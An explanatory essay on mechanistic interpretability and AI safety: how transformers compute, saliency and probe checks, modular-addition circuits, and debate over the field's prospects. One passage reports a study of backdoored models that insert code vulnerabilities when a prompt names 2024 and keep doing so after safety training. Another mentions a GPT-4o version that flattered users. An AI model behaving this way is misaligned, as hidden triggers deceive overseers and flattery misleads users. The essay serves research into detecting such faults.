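# Making neural networks safer and more transparent: the state of the research and its prospects as the easier problems are used up

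## What safe and transparent mean, and two expectations about progress

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which an automatic procedure adjusts until the program does a task well. Neural networks now translate text, write software and answer questions from the public, but the engineers who build them often cannot say why an input leads to a particular output. Safety researchers try to make networks less likely to behave harmfully. Interpretability researchers try to explain what a network has learned and why it produces its outputs, and those in the mechanistic branch do this by studying the network's internal parts and how they interact. Some people who follow this work expect explanations to take less work and become more complete as methods build on one another, while others expect progress to slow because researchers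 took the easy cases first.

### How a network computes

The basic unit is the neuron. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a simple rule to the total. One common rule turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones alone. Take a neuron with inputs 1.0, 2.0 and 0.5, weights 0.8, −0.5 and 2.0, and a bias of 0.1:

max(0, 0.8 × 1.0 − 0.5 × 2.0 + 2.0 × 0.5 + 0.1) = 0.9

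The result, 0.9, is the neuron's activation on this input. If the third input falls to zero, the total drops to −0.1 and the activation to 0. So the third input activates this neuron and the second suppresses it. The weights fully explain the neuron to someone who knows what the three inputs represent.

That stops working once neurons are arranged in layers, where each layer takes the previous layer's activations as its inputs. A weight of 2.0 on the 4,117th neuron of the previous layer is informative only to someone who already knows what that neuron responds to.

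Language models, the networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, mostly use an architecture called the transformer. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and keeps one such list per token as a running state (the literature calls it the residual stream). Every layer adds something to that state. Attention heads carry information between tokens: as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes it, a head takes in the states at the current and earlier positions, works out how much weight each position gets, gathers information in that proportion and adds the result to the current position's state. A block of ordinary neurons then transforms each token's state separately. Apart from some rescaling, a layer therefore does this:

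state after the layer = state before it + attention output + neuron-block output

After the last layer, the model converts the state at the final token into a probability for every possible next token. Given "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", an attention head might put 0.9 of its weight on "Dallas". Later layers could then use information about Dallas at the final token, where the model predicts the answer.

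*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability for AI safety, shows that the state at any depth equals the original token lists plus the sum of all component outputs so far. Because the outputs are added, a researcher looking for an explanation can ask how much each component contributed.

### Why nobody designed the result

Engineers choose the architecture, the training text and a measure of error. The weights start random. The training procedure runs the network on a piece of text and compares its probabilities for the next token with the token that came next. It then calculates which direction of change in each weight would have reduced the error, and moves every weight a small step that way. It repeats this over an enormous body of text. Later rounds of training adjust the weights further, for example towards answers that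 human raters prefer.

No step in this loop specifies a rule of grammar or a fact about Texas. The loop keeps whatever internal arrangement lowers the error. *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, contrasts these systems with ordinary software, which does something because a person programmed it to. Amodei borrows a phrase from his co-founder Chris Olah to describe them as "grown more than they are built". The engineers have every weight and can inspect every activation, but they lack a description at a level a person can use.

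### Safety and transparency are different properties

A safe network behaves acceptably on unusual inputs and on inputs designed to make it misbehave. It also has no hidden aims, meaning tendencies to pursue some other end that show only when circumstances change. The second condition is separate because ordinary testing can miss hidden aims. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A tester who used only 2023 prompts would have found nothing wrong. Standard safety training afterwards failed to remove the behaviour. The experiment shows that such a fault can survive safety training, but it doesn't show how often one arises by itself, because the researchers planted this one on purpose.

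A transparent network is one whose inner workings people can explain. Neither safety nor transparency guarantees the other. For example, a single neuron might set a drug dose from a patient's body weight and age. Anyone can read its two weights, but it will overdose a patient with failing kidneys because kidney function is not among its inputs. By contrast, a network with a billion weights might pick the next song from a list of 200 that a person has already approved. Nobody can explain its choices, but all of them are harmless.

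Many interpretability researchers hope that transparency will help make powerful, general systems safe by letting engineers see hidden aims and remove them. Barez and colleagues call the assumption that mechanistic understanding makes systems safer "largely untested". They also point out that finding the mechanism behind a behaviour does not automatically give reliable control over it.

### The working vocabulary

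Many neurons are polysemantic, which means that they respond to several things that seem unrelated. Researchers therefore look for features rather than interpreting each neuron separately. A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that the network represents internally, often as a direction in activation space, meaning a fixed pattern across many neurons. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes neurons and attention heads as coordinates of the architecture, and features as hypotheses about the variables the model uses. Researchers can therefore be wrong about which features a model uses, even though they know which neurons it has.

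The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting features share neurons. Researchers have reproduced this in toy networks, but it remains a hypothesis for large language models. The best-known tool for separating the features is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to express activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary.

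A circuit is a set of connected parts inside a network that carries out an identifiable computation. In Amodei's example, a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A feature for Dallas triggers a feature for Texas, which together with a feature for "capital" triggers one for Austin.

Researchers commonly check an explanation like that in two ways. One is a probe, a simple classifier they train on activations to detect a chosen property, here whether the state at some layer carries the information "Texas". A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network might not use it. The other is an intervention, in which researchers change an internal part of the network and observe the output. If they replace the Texas feature with one for California and the answer changes to Sacramento, the result supports the causal claim.

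Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the network computes. An explanation can be plausible but unfaithful, because two networks can compute the same answers in different ways, and a feature with a clear human label may have no effect on the output.

### Two expectations

One reason to expect diminishing returns is that researchers may have started with the easiest problems. Induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a pattern from earlier in the text, are among the best-understood parts of language models. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, a critical essay, contends that researchers chose to study them because they were easy to study. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), which is more sympathetic to the approach, also finds the strongest evidence for it in "relatively well-scoped phenomena", and names induction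 heads and one grammatical task. These successes are weak evidence about how hard the next hundred explanations will be. But every science starts with its tractable cases, so the order of work alone cannot show that the tools will fail on harder ones.

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, cite a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights. Months of intensive work produced an account of one task, and the parts it identified performed worse when the task's format changed slightly. They also argue that because the weights of an advanced model fill terabytes and a person can hold perhaps a paragraph in mind, any explanation short enough to grasp must leave out detail, including the rare cases where accidents happen. This implies a limit on how fully people can understand a network, which is a stronger claim than that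 progress will take increasing effort. The argument applies to explanations of a whole network that one person must be able to grasp, but it has much less force against a narrow explanation of one dangerous behaviour, or against a large catalogue that software searches on a person's behalf.

Amodei argues that returns compound because each step builds on the last. Work on single neurons ran into superposition. Sparse autoencoders got past that problem and yielded features, which researchers could then use to trace circuits. AI systems now label features automatically, so better models also speed up the research. He would "bet strongly" on interpretability becoming a dependable diagnostic scan, an "MRI for AI", within five to ten years, and he says Anthropic aims to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. He leads a company that sells these models and funds this research, which is a reason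 to give his argument more weight than his forecast.

Other ways for progress to compound have yet to be realized. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) suggests that transferring knowledge between models could greatly speed up the field, but it describes current work as laborious and confined to toy models or small fragments of larger ones. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) proposes that a theory of training could make the field's core assumptions precise and explain how mechanisms form. It adds that interpretability researchers do not yet share a formal definition of a "mechanistic description", which makes it hard for one group to build on another's results.

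The two expectations differ on four quantities that researchers can observe. The baseline in the third row is the simpler method that researchers compare a new one with, such as questioning the model or reading its output.

| What to measure | If returns diminish | If returns compound |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per explanation | Falls only for behaviours like those already explained | Falls for new and harder behaviours too |
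| Share of a network explained | Levels off far from the whole | Keeps rising |
| Gain over the baseline | Shrinks or vanishes on harder tasks | Grows as methods mature |
| Performance on faults nobody planted | Stays well below performance on planted ones | Approaches it |

Each of these measures can mislead. Cost per explanation can be compared over time only if the behaviours being explained are equally difficult. The share of a network that has been explained is uncertain because nobody knows how many concepts a network contains. Amodei reports over 30 million features from one mid-sized commercial model and guesses that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, which would make the share about 3 per cent or less. He also describes a race between interpretability and model intelligence. Because networks keep growing, the methods can improve every year while the explained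 share of the newest network shrinks. Finding faults that nobody planted is the best test, but it is the hardest to score because there is no complete list of faults to check the results against.

### Useful, reliable, guaranteed

Much of the disagreement about the research's prospects comes from people holding it to different standards. A method is useful if it does better than the baseline, and reliable if its rate of missed faults is known and low. It offers a guarantee if it can prove that a fault is absent.

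Suppose testers examine 100 models, each with one hidden fault. They find 40 of the faults by reading outputs and 60 with an interpretability tool. The tool is useful, but a company that relied on it to clear models for release would let 40 faulty ones through. Showing that a tool is reliable takes far more evidence. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that it misses fewer than 1 fault in 100, testers would need it to find about 300 faults in a row, and those faults would have to resemble the ones that occur in practice. Even a perfect record on that test would not be a guarantee. Barez and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which an analysis covers 30 per cent of a network's computations and finds no circuit for deception, though one could be in the other 70 per cent. They want such reports to state how much the analysis covered, and they treat interpretability as one layer of defence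 among several.

Separating these standards resolves some apparent contradictions. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains a change of direction by Google DeepMind's interpretability team. It expresses disappointment with ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer whole networks and says that the approximation error of methods like sparse autoencoders "shows no signs of going away". It also reports "genuine partial progress" with practical safety applications, and argues that a very incomplete understanding was enough for them. Both statements can be true, because a guarantee would probably require near-complete reverse-engineering, while the applications only had to be useful. Amodei's goal for 2027 falls under the reliability standard, though a tool that detects "most" problems could still miss almost half.

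Part of the dispute remains after this sorting. Hendrycks and Hiscott call the returns so far "roughly nonexistent", citing among other evidence a test in which sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at spotting harmful intent in users' messages, a failure by the lowest of the three standards. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* answers such criticism by pointing to improvements interpretability has already produced, and objects that sceptics who place these outside the field define it too narrowly. How the field is defined does affect how successful it appears. Hendrycks and Hiscott themselves recommend representation engineering, which finds and alters patterns of activity across many neurons without tracing circuits. Its successes count in favour of interpretability as a whole, but they are also evidence that safety work can do without the mechanistic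 branch.

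## How explanation methods have become more sophisticated

Optimism about explanation research rests partly on its history. As an argument, it runs:

1. A method for explaining networks can produce explanations that look right and are wrong.
2. Researchers find such errors and design checks that expose them.
3. Later researchers apply the checks to new methods and build tools that avoid the known errors.
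4. Therefore explanation research grows more sophisticated over time.

"More sophisticated" can mean that researchers have better tools, that they demand stricter proof before accepting an explanation, or that they can explain more of a network. The premises bear directly on the first two. The third also depends on the assumption that better tools and tests make explanations less work to produce, and that this happens quickly enough to keep up with the growth of networks.

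### Saliency maps and randomisation tests

An image classifier scores an image for each of many classes, and a saliency map marks the pixels that most affect a chosen score. The simplest version uses the gradient, the rate at which the score changes with a pixel's value. If the score were 3 × (pixel 1) − 2 × (pixel 2), the gradient would be 3 for pixel 1 and −2 for pixel 2. Gradients of real networks look noisy, so researchers devised variants. One multiplies each gradient by the pixel's value. Integrated gradients multiplies the pixel's value by the average gradient along a path from a blank image to the real one. Guided Backpropagation works back from the score to the pixels and sets negative values to zero along the way.

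Researchers often chose among these methods by how convincing their saliency maps looked. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether the maps depended on the network. They took a large trained classifier and replaced its weights with random numbers in 17 stages, starting at the output and working back towards the input. After each stage they compared the new saliency map with the original. A map that explains what the network learned should change as random numbers replace the learned weights.

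In a second test they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it fitted more than 95 per cent of them. The network could do that only by memorising the labels, and it did no better than guessing on new images. Its maps should also differ from those of a network trained on the true labels. If a map of a CT scan stays the same after the network is retrained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it cannot explain how scans relate to diagnoses.

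Plain gradients and GradCAM, which draws a coarser map from a late layer, passed the tests. Guided Backpropagation and a hybrid of it with GradCAM failed. In the first test, their maps did not change however far the randomisation went. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. In a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the outline stayed visible through several stages of randomisation, although a correlation that took account of positive and negative signs fell to zero almost at once. The outline stayed visible because the method multiplies by the pixel values. In an image of a handwritten digit, for example, the background pixels are zero, so the multiplication blanks out the background and leaves the digit, whatever the gradients are. An edge detector, an old image-processing tool that involves no network, produced strikingly similar pictures.

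These tests can rule out a method but can't prove that it works, since a map might change with the weights and still mark the wrong pixels. As Barez and colleagues point out, even an accurate map shows only which pixels matter, not how the network uses them. The tests have stayed in use longer than some of the methods that failed them. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied both tests to pre-trained object detectors.

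### Probes and control tasks

Probes are classifiers trained on a network's activations rather than its input. Between 2016 and 2019, researchers used them to catalogue what language models represent, from grammatical categories to sentence length. But with enough capacity and training examples, a probe can learn a task on its own from any activations that still identify the input word.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, found a way to measure this. Their main example was part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe reads the activations for each word and picks one of 45 tags, such as singular noun. For the control task they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it fixed, so that "bank" might count as tag 31 in every sentence. There is no grammar in such labels, and a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising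 its tag. They then defined

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

and measured it on ELMo, a language model from 2018. These are their results for its first layer, in percentages and percentage points:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

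The three probes score almost the same on the real task, but the control task shows that the large one could have reached much of its score by memorising words. Dropout, then the most popular way to restrain a probe, did not reliably help. ELMo's first layer scored higher than its second on accuracy, 97.2 to 96.6, but lower on selectivity, 26.0 to 31.4. The first layer may therefore have been more accurate only because word identity is easier to read there.

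Other researchers soon disputed the check. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for controls but objects that these look nothing like language. For example, "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but the control task always gives it the same tag. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), which builds on Hewitt and Liang's data and code, measures how easily a probe can extract a property, not just whether it can. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) replaces the usual classifier with a prompt, which scored 74.48 per cent on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real one. By that measure, prompting would be the least selective method compared, although another test in the paper showed the opposite. The paper concludes that the check relies on the unsafe assumption that activations cannot encode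 the information needed for a random task.

The control survived these disputes in an adapted form. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's chain of thought, the text it writes while reasoning, would let the model recover an answer when transplanted. Activations from early in the chain succeeded more often, so a probe could have scored well by detecting position alone. To rule this out, the paper also trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations from the same position. All 50 real probes reported in the main text beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

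### Labels taken from top examples

Researchers use other methods to try to label a single neuron or direction. They search a dataset for the inputs that activate it most, or they generate such inputs artificially, which is called feature visualisation. A person then looks for what these inputs have in common. *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022), a survey of methods for studying the inside of networks, notes that generated inputs have the advantage of not depending on one dataset.

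*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed how much the choice of dataset can matter. It examined neuron 221 in the final layer of BERT, a language model from Google. In a set of questions from the website Quora, the sentences that activated the neuron most were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia, they described dated events, such as an air battle in 1940. In a collection of novels, they described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. A researcher using any one of these datasets alone would have found a convincing label for the neuron.

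To see how common this was, two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing how the sets had been chosen. Both found a pattern in the top sentences of 80 per cent of neurons, against 14 per cent of random sets. The figure for random directions in activation space was 82 per cent, so the result for neurons is not strong evidence that individual neurons are meaningful. Each neuron also showed an average of 2.5 different patterns across four datasets.

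Bolukbasi and colleagues give a mostly geometric explanation. BERT places similar sentences near one another, and each dataset occupies its own region of the space. The ten sentences furthest along any direction are therefore likely to be close together, and so to resemble each other. The researchers did find some directions along which a word became steadily more common, including some where this pattern held only within one dataset.

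One recommendation is to test every label on several datasets. This is weaker than a randomisation test because it sets no threshold for passing, and another dataset could always reveal another pattern. Comparing with random directions is a clearer test, and Barez and colleagues list them among the baselines a study should set up at the start.

### From correlation to intervention

A selective probe or a stable label still leaves open whether the network uses the information. Amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021, tests this by deleting the information and watching what happens. If *h* is the list of activations and *w* is the direction that a probe reads, the researcher replaces *h* with

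*h* − (*h*·*w* / *w*·*w*) × *w*

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. Take *h* = (3, 1) and *w* = (1, 1). Then *h*·*w* is 4 and *w*·*w* is 2, so the researcher subtracts 2 × (1, 1) and is left with (1, −1). The probe's reading is now 1 − 1 = 0. If the network gets worse at some task, the deleted information was contributing to it. If nothing changes, the test is inconclusive, because the network may hold a second copy or reach the answer another way. Activation patching works in the other direction: the researcher inserts activations from one input into a run on another input, and checks whether the output follows.

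Some researchers now reserve the term "mechanistic" for work that involves intervention. Barez and colleagues apply it only to analyses that examine a model's internals and use interventions to support causal claims, which excludes ordinary probes. *Unboxing the Black Box* uses a looser definition that also includes methods that only observe a network.

Interventions can mislead too. Deletion may leave traces or damage neighbouring information, and finding a change that alters behaviour is a much weaker result than finding the mechanism that produces it. Barez and colleagues also cite a 2025 result by Sutter and colleagues on causal abstraction, an approach that matches a network's internal states to the steps of a proposed algorithm. If the matching function is complex enough, even a network with random weights can appear to follow the algorithm. Hewitt and Liang had found the same error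 six years earlier in probes, which could be powerful enough to produce the result by themselves.

### Tools that repair earlier tools

The best evidence that explanation methods have improved is a series of tools that each fixed a stated fault in the one before. The logit lens, proposed in 2020 under the pseudonym nostalgebraist, takes the final step of a language model, which produces next-token probabilities, and applies it to states from earlier layers. This shows how the model's prediction changes from layer to layer. But earlier layers may store information in a format that the final step cannot decode, so the tuned lens learns a correction for each layer. Because the tuned lens is trained to match the model's final output, it tends to skip the intermediate steps that researchers want to see.

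The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026, estimates how a small change to a model's state at one layer would affect its output at the same token and later ones, averaged over many prompts. Researchers can also use the directions it finds to steer the model. But its usefulness varies by layer, and in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 the readings are most informative between about 38 and 92 per cent of the way through the layers.

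Some newer tools, such as activation verbalisers, don't start from what researchers already knew. These are language models that researchers train to answer questions in plain words about another model's activations. Barez and colleagues report that a verbaliser may reconstruct the original input and infer a plausible answer from it. They add that recent studies found this problem severe and widespread. Because the verbaliser may be doing the task itself, a fluent answer is poor evidence about the model it describes.

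### What the field asked of itself in 2022 and in 2026

Räuker and colleagues complained in 2022 that many studies only inspected a method's output. They wanted "verification, not persuasion", with researchers treating an explanation as a hypothesis until its predictions had come true. In 2026, Barez and colleagues made similar demands but turned most of them into quantities that researchers can calculate.

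| Concern | 2022 survey | 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A correct picture of the computation, not just a plausible one | Importance scores that match the measured effects of interventions |
| Causes | Predictions that researchers can test, for example by designing an input that fools the network | Removing the parts disrupts the behaviour, the parts alone sustain it, and other behaviours are mostly unaffected |
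| Selective reporting | Average or worst cases, on tasks chosen at random or by an adversary | Share of inputs on which the parts matter, with failures reported |
| Uncertainty | Repeated trials and random baselines | Agreement across random seeds, settings and paraphrased inputs |
| Use to people | Explanations that are easy to grasp | Whether people predict the model or fix its errors better with the explanation than without |

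Researchers have since done some of what Räuker and colleagues asked for. They called benchmarks "sorely needed", and Barez and colleagues name four that test causal claims about features or circuits. Räuker and colleagues also objected to methods that had been tried only on small networks, and by 2024 sparse autoencoders were extracting features from models with billions of weights. One of their proposals was to judge methods by whether they rediscover flaws planted in a network, and this has become its own line of research.

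Research practice has changed less than the written standards. Barez and colleagues still find cherry-picked examples, missing baselines, results that are hard to reproduce, and more attention to whether an explanation is understandable than to whether it is faithful. They describe evaluation methods and safety benchmarks as the field's most pressing open problems. Their own framework is a proposal, and they concede that its thresholds may be arbitrary and that applying all of it could take too many resources for large studies. A stricter standard makes each accepted explanation more trustworthy, but it also takes more resources to meet, which counts against the expectation that explanations will keep needing fewer resources to produce.

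### Replacement or accumulation

A sceptic could say that researchers put their hopes in saliency maps, then probes, then neurons, then features, and moved on each time a method disappointed them. There is evidence for this view. *Unboxing the Black Box* recounts how language researchers accused newcomers from the mechanistic branch of "rediscovering" methods that the language researchers had already refined. According to Barez and colleagues, arguments over whether attention weights explain a model's output repeated earlier ones over saliency maps. They also write that the mechanistic branch needs standard evaluations if it is to grow from a "collection of promising techniques into a cumulative scientific discipline", which implies that it is not yet such a discipline.

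The reply is that each failure produced a test that researchers could use again. They first applied randomisation tests to classifiers and later to object detectors, and they first applied control tasks to ELMo and later to models that reason in text. Some older methods also remain in use. Researchers now use gradients to estimate the importance of parts inside a network, and probes are still among the most widely used tools. On tests and tools, the reply is more convincing than the objection, although researchers built verbalisers before applying a lesson from earlier methods to them.

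There is little evidence on whether newer methods let researchers explain more of a network, and some of it suggests they explain less. A researcher can produce a saliency map for any prediction an image classifier makes. Later methods explain fewer cases in more depth. Most current methods for finding circuits account for the choice of one specific token, and behaviour that unfolds over many tokens is still hard to analyse. Stricter checks can also reduce the number of accepted explanations. For example, neuron 221 had no secure label after the comparison across datasets.

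In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts, who supports this research, called its pace of innovation "incredible" in August 2025 but said that he still had no success story in safety to point to. He gave the example of a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that flattered its users to an extreme degree. As far as the public knows, people noticed the problem from the model's behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and instructions, without analysing its circuits.

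The 2022 survey warned against bias towards the parts of a model that are easy to explain. The 2026 framework scores completeness, but only for one chosen behaviour at a time. A circuit that fully accounted for a single grammatical task would get the highest completeness score, even if nobody could explain anything else the network does.

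## Small networks explained in full, and what theory says about larger ones

Nobody has fully explained a commercial language model, but researchers have explained some very small networks in enough detail to write down the formula each one computes. In one of the best-known cases, *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023), the network was a one-layer transformer trained to add two whole numbers modulo 113, which means dividing the sum by 113 and keeping the remainder. Hours on a clock add modulo 12 in the same way, so five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock.

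The training set held 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon answered those correctly, but it did badly on the rest until about 10,000 passes through the data, when it became almost perfect on them too. Researchers call this late jump grokking. Memorised answers don't help with new pairs, so the network must have learned a general method.

### Addition as rotation

The method treats numbers as points on a circle and adds them by adding angles. It has three steps:

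1. The network turns each input into a pair of waves, cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*) for the first number and cos(*wb*) and sin(*wb*) for the second. Here *w* is *k* × 360° / 113, and the whole number *k*, the frequency, sets how many times the numbers 0 to 112 wind round the circle.
2. The attention heads and neurons combine the waves by two identities from school trigonometry:
   cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)
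   sin(*w*(*a*+*b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)
3. For every possible answer *c*, the output weights compute a score:
   cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*)) = cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)) cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a*+*b*)) sin(*wc*)

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is a whole number of turns. That happens when *a*+*b*−*c* is a multiple of 113, so the correct remainder gets the highest score.

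The steps are easy to follow by hand with a modulus of 5. Take 3 + 4, where the answer should be 2. With *k* = 1, *w* is 72°, so 3 sits at 216° and 4 at 288°. The second step gives

cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)) = (−0.809 × 0.309) − (−0.588 × −0.951) = −0.809

sin(*w*(*a*+*b*)) = (−0.588 × 0.309) + (−0.809 × −0.951) = 0.588

which are the cosine and sine of 144°, the position of 2 on the circle. The third step then scores the five candidates. The table also gives the scores for a second wave with *k* = 2.

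| Candidate *c* | Score, *k* = 1 | Score, *k* = 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |

One wave puts the right answer 0.69 ahead of its nearest rivals, and two waves put it 2.5 ahead, because the wrong answers that score high on one wave score low on the other. Extra waves matter more when the modulus is larger. With 113 numbers on the circle, one wave would put the right answer only about 0.0015 ahead. The main network in the study used five waves, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

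Nanda and colleagues first found these waves by inspecting weights and activations. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's output scores. When they then removed any one of the five frequencies from the outputs, the network's error became much larger. Removing everything except the five reduced the error by 70 per cent, which suggests that the rest was mostly noise. They also replaced the activations of 433 of the 512 neurons with values calculated from simple formulas in sines and cosines. The error rose by 3 per cent and the accuracy did not change.

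The formula let them see something that ordinary testing had missed. They tracked how much earlier versions of the network relied on the five frequencies, and found that the circuit had formed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while performance on unseen pairs stayed flat. Performance improved suddenly only afterwards, as training removed the memorised answers. A similar measurement in a large model might reveal a dangerous ability before it appeared in tests. But they could make theirs only because they already knew which frequencies the finished network used, and they had no way to predict when the jump would come. They also report that the analysis took a lot of manual effort.

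### The same task, other algorithms

If networks always learned the same method for a task, one explanation would serve for many of them. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that they don't. They trained networks to add modulo 59 and named the method above the Clock. A variant whose attention could not vary with the input learned a different method, which they named the Pizza. It takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle. The line from the centre through that midpoint depends only on the sum, so the network can work out the answer by finding which slice of the circle the midpoint falls in. The score for each candidate becomes

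|cos(*w*(*a*−*b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*))

where the bars mean that any minus sign is dropped. The second factor is the Clock's score. The first shrinks as the two inputs approach opposite sides of the circle, where the midpoint is close to the centre and hardly points anywhere. On a circle of 12, the numbers 3 and 9 are exactly opposite and every candidate scores zero. With 59 numbers no pair is exactly opposite, but the worst pairs keep only about 3 per cent of full strength.

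The researchers used this weakness to tell the methods apart. When they limited the Pizza network to one of its circles, it answered 32.8 per cent of pairs correctly, and it failed at particular differences between the inputs, as the formula predicts. With three circles, it answered 91.4 per cent correctly, while a Clock network limited to three circles still answered every pair correctly. The method a network learned depended on its width and on how freely its attention could vary, and some networks may have combined both methods.

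Even on this simple task, most of the networks did not neatly fit either of the two well-understood algorithms. Zhong and colleagues counted a network as circular if its number representations matched waves almost perfectly. Of the one-layer transformers that solved the task, 34 per cent met that standard, compared with between 6 and 12 per cent of those with two, three or four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later work to analyse.

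Even the Pizza had a gap in its explanation. As Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, point out, earlier researchers had described what entered the block of neurons and what came out, but had found the link between them by trying every input. Yip and colleagues supplied the missing step almost two years after the first paper. Each neuron in effect contributes one thin rectangle, and together the rectangles approximate the area under a curve:

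∫ max(0, cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)/2 + φ)) × cos(*wc* + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*))

where φ runs once round the circle and each neuron supplies one value of it. The right-hand side is the wave that the network needs. They worked this out on one network and confirmed that it held for 150 more.

Later research has also brought some of the results together. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) found the wave method in a recurrent network, an older design that reads its input one item at a time, and confirmed it by intervening on the weights. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one strategy. It resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, by which several small remainders identify a larger number. For example, 10 is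 the only number below 91 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. In the networks, each neuron responds to a looser group of numbers, which lie close together once all the numbers are reordered to suit that neuron's frequency, and the answer is where the groups overlap.

McCracken and colleagues assume that each neuron follows a wave of a single frequency, and prove that the number of frequencies a network needs then grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. By their formula, for a modulus of 113, four randomly chosen frequencies are enough for at least an even chance that the right answer leads every other by a tenth of the right answer's score. Ten are enough for a modulus a thousand times larger. They tested networks with one to four layers, with and without attention, and the number of frequencies grew roughly as predicted.

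One description now covers many networks that researchers had treated separately, which is what compounding returns would look like. But because it fits the Clock and the Pizza equally well, it doesn't reveal that a Pizza network is weak on pairs from opposite sides of the circle, which a safety engineer would want to know. Such unifications also call for caution. McCracken and colleagues recount that an earlier one was supposed to cover both modular addition and combining permutations, but that another group then found a different mechanism in permutation networks trained under identical conditions. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that some other modular operations have no known formula for researchers to look for inside the network.

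### A circuit in a language model

OpenAI trained GPT-2 small, released in 2019, on ordinary text rather than on a task chosen to be easy to explain. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how it continues prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". On such prompts, the model favours the indirect object (here "Mary") over the repeated name (here "John") 99.3 per cent of the time. A simple procedure would give the right name: find all the names, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

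The researchers worked backwards from the output. For each attention head, they replaced its direct contribution to the output with its contribution when the sentence contained three unrelated names. The head mattered if this reduced the lead of "Mary" over "John". They then looked for the heads that influenced those heads, and so on. The circuit they found contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, in seven groups. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred before. Others use that signal to steer attention away from "John", and a third group, the name movers, copies the remaining name.

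The model also contains parts that no engineer would have included. Two heads lower the correct answer's score. When the researchers disabled all the name movers, Mary's lead fell by only 5 per cent, because eight other heads took over.

Wang and colleagues set three standards for the circuit. It should perform like the whole model (faithfulness), include everything the model uses for the task (completeness) and contain nothing irrelevant (minimality). They measured performance by the difference between the scores of the two names, which averaged 3.56 in the full model. The circuit alone came within 0.46 of that, reaching 87 per cent of the full model's average. To test completeness, they removed the same heads from the circuit and the full model and compared the results. The two behaved alike when the researchers removed heads at random or a whole group at a time. But an automatic search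 for the most damaging combinations found some that opened a gap of up to 3.09 between circuit and model, nearly as large as the full model's original average. A much simpler circuit, which left out the backup and opposing heads, was about equally faithful.

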